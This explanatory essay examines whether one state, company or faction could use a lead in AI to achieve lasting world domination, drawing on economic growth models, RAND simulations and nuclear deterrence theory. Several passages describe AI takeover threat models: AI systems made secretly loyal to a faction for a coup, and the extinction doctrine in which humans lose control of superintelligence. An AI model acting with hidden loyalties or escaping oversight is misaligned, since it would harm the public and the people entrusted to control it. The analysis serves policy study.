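# AI and the Contest for Global Hegemony: How One Power Could Come to Dominate, and Whether Rivals Could Settle Instead

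## What would it mean for one power to dominate the world through AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing programs, planning or designing machines. Governments now treat it as a source of national power, as earlier governments treated steel and nuclear physics. Researchers in AI and international relations ask whether one actor could get so far ahead in AI that it could impose its will on everyone else and keep that position permanently. The main case is the rivalry between the United States and China.

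Rivals who believed that one power could come to dominate the world through AI might race, sabotage each other's projects or go to war. They might also negotiate a settlement that fixes how they divide or share power. A settlement needs verification, a way for each side to check that the others are complying. It also has to overcome what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which one side would later gain by breaking the agreement and nothing could stop it.

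### Hegemons, old and new

A hegemon is an actor strong enough to set the terms on which all others live. Past hegemons set those terms rather loosely. Britain in 1870 had the largest navy, the leading industrial economy and the world's main financial centre, but it could not stop Prussia from defeating France and uniting Germany. It also could not keep its inventions at home. In the late 1870s two British cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, worked out how to make good steel from phosphorus-rich ore. Germany had plenty of this ore, German firms licensed the process, and by 1900 Germany made more steel than Britain.

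The United States was even more dominant in 1992. The Soviet Union had just dissolved, and no other state came close to American military strength. But Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, China was growing fast with the help of foreign capital and technology, and George H. W. Bush, who had been president during the Soviet collapse, lost the November election.

An entrenched hegemon would have none of these troubles. Entrenchment here means a position of power that no rival, revolt or succession can undo.

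The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supplied much of the vocabulary for how AI might lead to world domination, defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a stricter test, under which the leader must have an effective answer to every possible move by its opponents. A state that could win any war but would lose ten cities to one surviving enemy submarine would fail that test. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes a sweeping advantage from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave a rival with nothing to threaten the leader with. An AI-enabled cyberweapon that wrecked a rival's power grid would give its owner a sweeping advantage but not a strategic monopoly,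 because the rival would still have its nuclear deterrent.

An actor can have such an advantage and not use it. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use them to conquer the Soviet Union. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks an artificial system would not be held back by many of the things that restrain people in this position, such as a dislike of staking everything on one gamble.

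If an actor fully used its advantage, the result would be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this authority could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term covers much more than world dictatorship. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a superintelligent machine that kept the peace and otherwise stayed out of sight, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A joint institution that rivals built to avoid domination by one another would also be a singleton if it had enough power over them. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which two or more actors hold enough power that none can dictate to the rest.

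Bostrom sees an attraction in singletons because they can end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot. The danger is that a bad singleton would have no outside world to correct it. When a single state ruins itself today, competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, people emigrate, better techniques arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to a country that does things better. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence because political authority has also been splitting, with United Nations membership rising from 51 at its founding to 193 now.

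### Why AI might remove the old limits

Hegemons have depended on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991 a coup attempt in Moscow failed partly because officers of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the point that even a dictator today relies on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the state. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack could take over much of that work. These systems would refuse orders only if someone had built them to, and a developer or intruder could instead make them secretly loyal to one person or faction.

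A dictatorship can also end after its ruler dies. Francisco Franco governed Spain until his death in 1975, and three years later the country had a democratic constitution. An AI system does not age and its operators can copy it, so a ruler might leave orders that machines keep carrying out after his death. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this, combined with cheap surveillance of a whole population, could produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Bostrom argued similarly in 2005 that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable by catching every internal challenge early, though he also noted that strong cryptography makes central control harder.

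Of these limits, experts disagree most about the spread of technology to rivals. Advanced AI might do AI research itself, so that each advance speeds up the next and the leader pulls further ahead. Rivals would then be unable to catch up as German steelmakers once did. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the leading state may not gain a decisive military advantage if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the machines of the Industrial Revolution did. Rivals could also steal the leader's models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model given enough compute (processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that well-resourced spies will probably be able to steal weights for some time yet, which would let competitors catch up repeatedly.

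The theft argument is good, but a thief would still need the chips to run the stolen models and the skill to improve them. If the leader's models were improving every week, a copy would soon be out of date. So AI could weaken some of the three old limits more easily than others. A government could gradually replace officials and soldiers with systems well short of superintelligence, but shutting rivals out permanently would take either force or a lead that reinforces itself.

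### Who could attempt it

The obvious candidate for a dominant power is a state, since it already has an army, a police force and territory. A company might have the best models before any government does, but it has no army and its data centres are in some state's territory. A government acting with its companies would combine their models with its own force and territory. A coalition could also dominate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI together for "robust military superiority". Middle powers, meaning states with real economic or technical strength but no AI programme able to rival the leaders', could hardly seek dominance alone, but they might be important members of a coalition.

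The dominant power could also be a small group inside any of these. Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to plot a takeover are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that this could happen even in established democracies. A victory for the United States is therefore different from a victory for a few Americans, though much writing about the AI race treats them as the same.

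Before June 2026, people could only guess whether a company could act against its own government, or whether a government could simply take what its companies had built. Events that month provided some evidence.

Relations between Washington and Anthropic were already bad. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models because it would not loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that no American firm had received that label before. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing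 them to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

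In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely relied on export-control rules that let it require a licence by private letter, without public comment. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but they had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model, and it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The government did not publish the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls its breadth unprecedented.

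The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Because the order was unpublished, outsiders had little evidence for judging either account.

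Within two weeks, officials turned to OpenAI and asked it to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI complied. At first only about 20 companies got the model, all with government approval, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI publicly objected to the procedure becoming "the long-term default".

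Both restrictions were short. The department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to give the government its future frontier models for testing before release. OpenAI announced a general launch a week later. A White House official then told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, however, the Center for American Progress calls the scheme voluntary in name only. Events in June fit that description better than the official's.

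So the American government can cut a company off from its customers in an evening, but that is far short of commanding it. As Anthropic described it, the order did not give the state the models or direct the company's research, and Anthropic had twice refused the government that year, over the Pentagon's terms and over withdrawing Fable. Still, a company that hoped to dominate the world by itself would first have to overcome a government with this power. Other countries also had reason to take note, because the order was aimed at foreigners, including allies, and their governments had no say in it.

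### Three views of what AI will bring

How much all of this matters depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts the public statements of researchers, executives and officials into three camps. It was written by staff at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. The paper ends with a plea for international coordination, but its three categories are useful even to readers who do not share its politics.

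Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. The argument runs in steps:

1. AI takes over AI research, and human ability no longer sets the pace.
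2. Progress compounds, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it.
3. The leader turns its AI to weapons, missile defence, cyberattack and automated industry.
4. It can then disarm its rivals at little cost to itself, or threaten to, and shut down every other AI programme.

The best-known version is *The Free World Must Prevail* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that the free world's survival depends on the race. Amodei has written more hopefully of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies turn a lead in AI into a lasting one. Every step can fail, but *Against racing to AGI* doubts the third in particular, because robotics has advanced slowly and a state needs more than software to build an arsenal. The whole doctrine also assumes that the builders of a superintelligence will control it.

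The extinction doctrine holds that the AI itself would become the hegemon, not the power that wins the race to build it. Its adherents mostly accept the same forecast of fast, self-reinforcing progress, but they expect people to lose control of the AI, so that humanity dies out or permanently loses its power to decide anything.

The replacement doctrine treats AI as an ordinary technology, though possibly a very important one. AI takes over much or even most human work, science speeds up and many people may lose their jobs, but sovereign states survive, labour and capital still matter, and no single actor takes control of the others. Many in this camp also expected slow progress. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said human-level AI would take "years, if not decades". The expectation of slow progress looks weaker at the end of 2026, when AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians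 had failed to prove for generations. But the claim about states and economies does not depend on it, because even if AI advanced very quickly, the leader could still face rivals with nuclear weapons and good spies.

The three camps overlap. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all of them: for the durable advantage of democracies, for a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, and for an essay on AI curing diseases in a world whose institutions survive. Someone who is unsure how AI will turn out can reasonably give weight to each outcome, and a government planning for AI faces the same uncertainty.

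### The leading actors in December 2026

Trump told reporters in May that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", according to the legal publication Lawfare. Public comparisons of AI models support this and put the lead at a matter of months. The strongest generally available models come from the American companies Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4). In November the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single scale, found Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months.

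In compute, Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of operating AI data centres put Colossus 2 first, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. It belongs to xAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Public comparisons of American and Chinese models cover only released systems, and the leading laboratories keep stronger ones in-house, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than it appears. The American lead is held by competing companies rather than by the US government, and Anthropic and OpenAI are closer to each other than either is to the best Chinese open-weight developers.

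## Could an AI lead grow into lasting economic dominance?

American AI companies now lead Chinese ones by a few months. In an ordinary economy, such a lead would matter very little. If output grows by 3 percent a year, a country that is six months ahead is about 1.5 percent richer. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argues that advanced AI could change this, and that the leading country might come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. He calls the argument speculative, and he does not consider whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

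### How a gap in time becomes a gap in output

In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Growth of this kind is exponential, and output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ · e^(gt)

where Y₀ is output at the start and g is the growth rate. If two countries have the same g, the term e^(gt) cancels when we divide one output by the other, so their ratio never changes. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size.

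Growth is superexponential when the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson expects this once machines can do nearly all mental and physical work, because a country could then spend its output on more workers, in the form of chips and robots. These would produce more output, which could be spent the same way. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

For the superexponential case Davidson uses a hyperbolic equation:

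Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here k measures the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. As kY₀t approaches 1, output approaches infinity. No real economy could do that, so the equation can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

The smaller country follows the same growth curve as the larger one, a fixed number of years later. If the leader's economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's and both grow at 3 percent a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, that 14-year gap spans seven doublings. The leader then produces 2⁷ = 128 times as much as its rival, or over 99 percent of their combined output, even though the rival has not become poorer and is still 14 years behind.

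### A six-month lead, worked through

A lead of months needs much faster growth to have the same effect. Suppose the leader's output takes 12 months to double for the first time, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before: 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1 and so on. A rival starts from the same size six months later and follows the same path. The doubling times add up to 60 months in all, and a smooth curve through them is

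Y(t) = Y₀ · (1 − t/60)^(−3.1)

with t in months. For the rival, t − 6 replaces t. With starting output set at 1, the two economies develop like this:

| Month | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 24 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 36 | 17 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 67% |
| 48 | 148 | 42 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 54 | 1,280 | 148 | 8.6 | 90% |
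| 57 | 11,000 | 360 | 30 | 97% |
| 58.5 | 95,000 | 640 | 148 | 99% |

After three years of very fast growth, the leader is only twice as rich as its rival. Nearly all the divergence comes in the last year, when output doubles several times within six months. The leader passes 99 percent of combined output shortly after month 58, when its economy is more than 50,000 times its original size and doubles about every 11 days. If energy use rose in proportion to output, an economy that began at America's present size would by then need roughly as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

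The outcome therefore depends heavily on when the acceleration stops. If growth stopped accelerating at month 36, the leader's output would keep doubling every 5.4 months, the pace reached by then. The rival would reach the same pace half a year later, and the leader's output would settle at about 2.2 times the rival's. If growth itself stopped at month 36, the rival would catch up at month 42.

Davidson accepts that a leader would eventually hit the limits of technology and that others would then catch up, but he thinks it could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage over anyone confined to the planet. If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, a leader with 90 percent of world output would get 90 percent of them and keep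 that share after losing its technological lead. If the first country to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60 percent of output could also increase its share. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take that much, and rivals who saw this coming might insist on agreeing beforehand how to divide space.

### Trade and suppliers

The growth curves leave out trade, which makes trading partners grow together. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if every country got the same AI at once and the others went on trading with each other, an isolated United States would fall behind. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

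Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI might gain lasting economic dominance. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If the United States' output similarly grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, its share would rise to just over 70 percent. The same growth would take China from about 20 percent to two-thirds. Britain's rise is a weak precedent, though, because it took four centuries and still left Britain with only 8 percent of world output.

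A coalition looks more realistic. Davidson puts the United States at 25 percent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, the United Kingdom at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5. The total is 50.5 percent, so on present figures the bloc would fall below half if even Australia stayed out. Middle powers would therefore have real bargaining power, at least until AI changed these shares.

No country is self-sufficient either. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep that share, and it would soon recover if its economy doubled every few months. But a break in trade would not hurt every country equally, and one that lost access to ASML's machines could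 suffer far more than those that still had them. Davidson expects a leader to decouple gradually, or to threaten to leave to get better terms.

Construction times are another obstacle. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, estimates that a chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years. But in the illustration above, the whole economy doubles five times in under three and a half years. Robots and better planning might shorten construction a lot, but they would have to do so for mines and power stations as well as chip plants.

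A winning bloc could also split. If 51 equal members of a group of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to form the bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a strong common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent any part of it from breaking away.

### Copying the leader

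Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that others had developed. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped competitors, because it included a graph of how performance rose when the model used more computing power on an answer. Customers can also train their own systems on the output of a model they rent, and engineers can take a robot apart to see how it works.

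The leader's own companies would speed the spread of AI's economic gains to other countries. AI supplies mental work, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, and most of these are outside any one country. Davidson gives the example of superintelligent American systems telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Competition among American AI companies for such contracts might leave most of the profit with the Germans.

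Davidson's conclusion therefore holds only if the leader has more than half of world output, accepts a short-term loss, acts as one and tries hard to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States would do this by default, because blocking profitable sales would make Americans poorer and shut out fellow democracies. A small group that had seized power might do it, or an American-led coalition that extended today's chip controls to leave authoritarian states behind.

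The condition weakens the claim that a country could dominate without aggression. If a government cut most of the world off from the most valuable technology ever made in order to make other countries economically irrelevant, it would look aggressive to them even if this were legal.

But technology can spread without closing the income gap between countries. Income per head in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, although the patents of the Industrial Revolution expired long ago.

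### Could a small state or a single company do it?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the *AI 2027* forecasting scenario, replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that the leader might not have to try very hard. If AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to reverse-engineer a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. Six months at that speed equals 50 years of ordinary progress. Espionage would also decline, because no human employee would know the important secrets. Kokotajlo concluded that even Israel could outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He thought even a blockade might fail, depending on how much raw material and industry a robot economy needs to start.

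Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too. Germany could use slightly worse Chinese systems or rent American ones, and the AI would speed up its copying. Kokotajlo agreed that this would nearly restore the old rate of copying, but he expected AI six months behind to be far too weak at such a time. Davidson found that plausible for the fastest scenarios. He was less sure that robots and factories could double every few months so soon, or that a leader could do without ASML. ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait half a year for the runner-up.

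Kokotajlo also dropped a version of the Israel example in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power, because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly. This is a large concession, since most of the compute needed to get six months ahead is in the United States and China. He called the remaining case, in which Israel got there first anyway, unlikely.

Economic dominance would be even harder for a single company to achieve. Davidson estimates that the world's productive physical capital, meaning its factories, machines, buildings and infrastructure, is worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a competitor caught up. If its capital doubled every month, nine doublings would leave it with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If its capital doubled once a year,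 which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would end with $1.7 trillion.

After the exchange, Davidson decided that he had started his timeline too early. The company's AI would keep improving after AGI, so the company would have better technology and more time than he had allowed. He now thinks a company's chances are better than he first wrote, but he would still bet against it. The company would have one advantage over a country, since it could refuse to sell anything that helped its rivals. But it would also need its government to let it acquire more industry than the rest of the world combined, which is hard to imagine after Washington's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026.

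### RAND's model of when a lead lasts

Sytsma modeled the same problem, allowing a lead to either fade or grow. A bloc has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma adds that such an advantage would not by itself allow the leader to coerce anyone.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. Both use AI that can fully replace human labour, and the leader has a head start that wears off. In the simplest case hardware is plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Write X for the gap in the quality of the two blocs' technology and Z for the gap in how widely they use AI, both on a logarithmic scale. Once the head start is over, the gaps change at these rates:

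dX/dt = aX + bZ

dZ/dt = cX + dZ

The number a is negative if technology leaks to the follower faster than the leader can build on it, and positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI. At −0.14, the gap halves every five years. The number b measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and c measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. The number d, which is always negative, measures how fast the follower catches up in use. The lead fades only if a + d is below zero and a × d is greater than b × c.

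The second of these requirements means that a lead can grow even if technology leaks. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink quickly on its own. But b and c are both 0.9, and the lead grows because wide use improves the technology and better technology widens its use. This effect (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) outweighs the shrinking (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). In another example, a and d are −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1, and the lead disappears.

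Scarce hardware makes the outcome less predictable. A chip shortage slows the leader by limiting how widely it can use its AI. But a richer bloc can also pay for more chip plants and data centres, and if it invests enough of its extra income in them, the shortage eventually holds back only the follower.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and a wide range of values for the other inputs. With a six-month head start and fast investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 53 percent of runs. The lead grew but stayed below that level in 27 percent, and faded in 20 percent. Longer head starts made a 100-fold gap more common, up to 62 percent of runs at 24 months, but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about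 30 percent richer after 20 years.

The 53 percent figure depends on the range Sytsma chose for a, which is positive when AI progress is self-reinforcing, so it should not be read as a probability. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 63 percent of all runs started with a positive value. Roughly four in five of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others, and they made up 96 percent of all runs that reached it. Someone who thinks self-reinforcing progress is unlikely should therefore expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the headline figures.

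The top of that range comes from a short calculation:

a ≈ 0.25 × 0.5 × (m − 1) × 1.4

In this formula, m is the factor by which automated research speeds up AI software, and 1.4 is that software's current yearly growth rate on a logarithmic scale. The 0.5 is the assumed share of technological quality that depends on software, and the 0.25 is the assumed share of the speed-up that the leader keeps to itself. With m = 4, the formula gives about 0.5. The two assumed shares are little more than guesses, and halving either one halves the result.

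How much an AI lead adds to a country's economic advantage depends heavily on whether growth becomes explosive. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, an earlier RAND paper (Sytsma 2025), modelled an economy in which AI can replace human workers and researchers and one in which AI only assists them. The economy where AI can replace people grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, with total growth typically around 4 to 6 percent. That would be a historic boom for a rich country, but at 6 percent growth, a six-month lead puts a country ahead by only about 3 percent of output.

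### Is the leader pulling away?

The best public evidence of self-reinforcing progress came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

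METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered that number very uncertain and gave a range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. Human researchers still directed the work, mostly using AI as an assistant. Employees guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. It also warned that its index could overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw nothing that would seriously hold up further progress in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

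A twofold speed-up gives a value of about 0.18 for *a* in Sytsma's formula. That is positive, but the technology gap would double only about every four years if nothing else added to it. The comparison is rough, because METR measured overall progress rather than software alone. The formula also assumes that only the leader has AI that speeds up research, but its competitors use AI in their research too. Most importantly, faster progress on benchmarks is not the same as faster growth of economic output. METR's finding supports the early part of Davidson's argument, in which AI improves AI, but does not test the part about robots and factories.

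However, AI capabilities become cheap very quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) puts the fall at about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Chinese open-weight models also lag by only a short time.

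This is good evidence against a monopoly on any particular capability, but weaker evidence against Davidson's argument, because followers who always get the leader's AI a few months late are in the same position as the rival in the illustration. Their lag does little harm while economies grow slowly, but it would leave them far behind if output started to double every few weeks. A lag that shrank as the leader sped up would be better evidence against him, but comparisons of released models cannot show that.

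### Export controls and secrecy

A country that wanted to keep its AI lead would have to control what leaves the country, and both leading powers have begun to do so. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it used its export-control powers to restrict access to an AI model.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already made public in papers or open-source releases, and proposes simpler licences for open-source exports. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list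 takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). With these exemptions, the rules would do little to stop the spread of open-weight models, which are how most Chinese AI now reaches the rest of the world.

Companies have their own reasons to keep secrets. Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and that he also cited commercial sensitivity. A company can withhold its research methods without losing customers, but refusing to sell its models abroad would cost it a large part of its revenue.

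Sytsma also simulated controls imposed by the follower rather than the leader, starting once the leader's income had reached five times the follower's. A strong package, combining tight limits on advanced chips with restrictions on supply chains and data-centre construction, prevented a 100-fold income gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, though there were only about 80 such runs. With self-reinforcing progress, the package prevented such a gap in 12 percent of runs, or about 25 percent if the follower acted earlier. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented it in 19 percent of runs without self-reinforcing progress and 1 percent of runs with it.

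Few followers could apply the strong package, because it requires leverage over the leader's suppliers. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have that leverage in parts of the chip industry, and China has it in rare earths.

American policy also shows how hard it is for a leader to keep its technology at home. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which earlier rules had kept out of China, to approved customers there, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Davidson's argument requires a leader determined enough to refuse that money.

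## Could an AI lead defeat nuclear deterrence?

The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they have failed to make Kim Jong Un give up his nuclear weapons. That ratio is ten times the one Sytsma used to mark an extreme economic lead. A country that won the economic contest outright might therefore still be unable to dominate a rival that could destroy its cities.

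In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview, two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace say they think the power an AI lead can bring depends largely on whether AI undermines the second strike, nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. If enough of a state's weapons would survive to devastate the attacker, attacking it first is suicidal. When two states can each retaliate this way against the other, they are in a condition of mutual assured destruction.

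In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons protect weaker states. States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities. With nuclear weapons they can destroy the cities without defeating the army, so even a small, poor state can threaten enough damage to make an invasion not worthwhile. Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a richer one.

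### What an attacker would have to do

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications through which its leaders order a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back. Nuclear strategists call an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces a counterforce strike. If the attack leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with, they call it a "splendid first strike".

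Nuclear states have made it hard to destroy all their weapons in a first strike by spreading them out. The United States keeps them in underground silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that can leave their bases and hide, while Britain relies on submarines alone. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could make the attack fail.

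Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to be opened if the commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, adds two more obstacles. Some states may launch on warning, firing when their sensors detect an attack and before any warhead lands. There is also a taboo against any use of nuclear weapons, since even a perfect strike on a large arsenal was expected to kill tens of millions through fallout.

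World domination would require more than disarming one rival. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states with a total of about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles. An American attack that completely disarmed China would leave Russia with roughly 4,400 warheads, and Russia's leaders would have good reason to think they were next.

### The case that AI could do it

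The military part of the dominance doctrine is the claim that an AI lead would defeat even nuclear deterrents. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives one of the more detailed arguments for it. Pimpale thinks deterrence has been safe because the requirements for a disarming strike are too expensive to meet, and that AI could make them cheap.

The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research and development to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. While its rival still paid the old prices, a leader could build satellites and underwater drones to find hidden forces,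 and interceptors to stop the missiles that survived.

Pimpale supports the forecast with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. Most of this is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to production and launches. If AI made all this office work free and changed nothing else, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold cut, production and launch costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80 percent.

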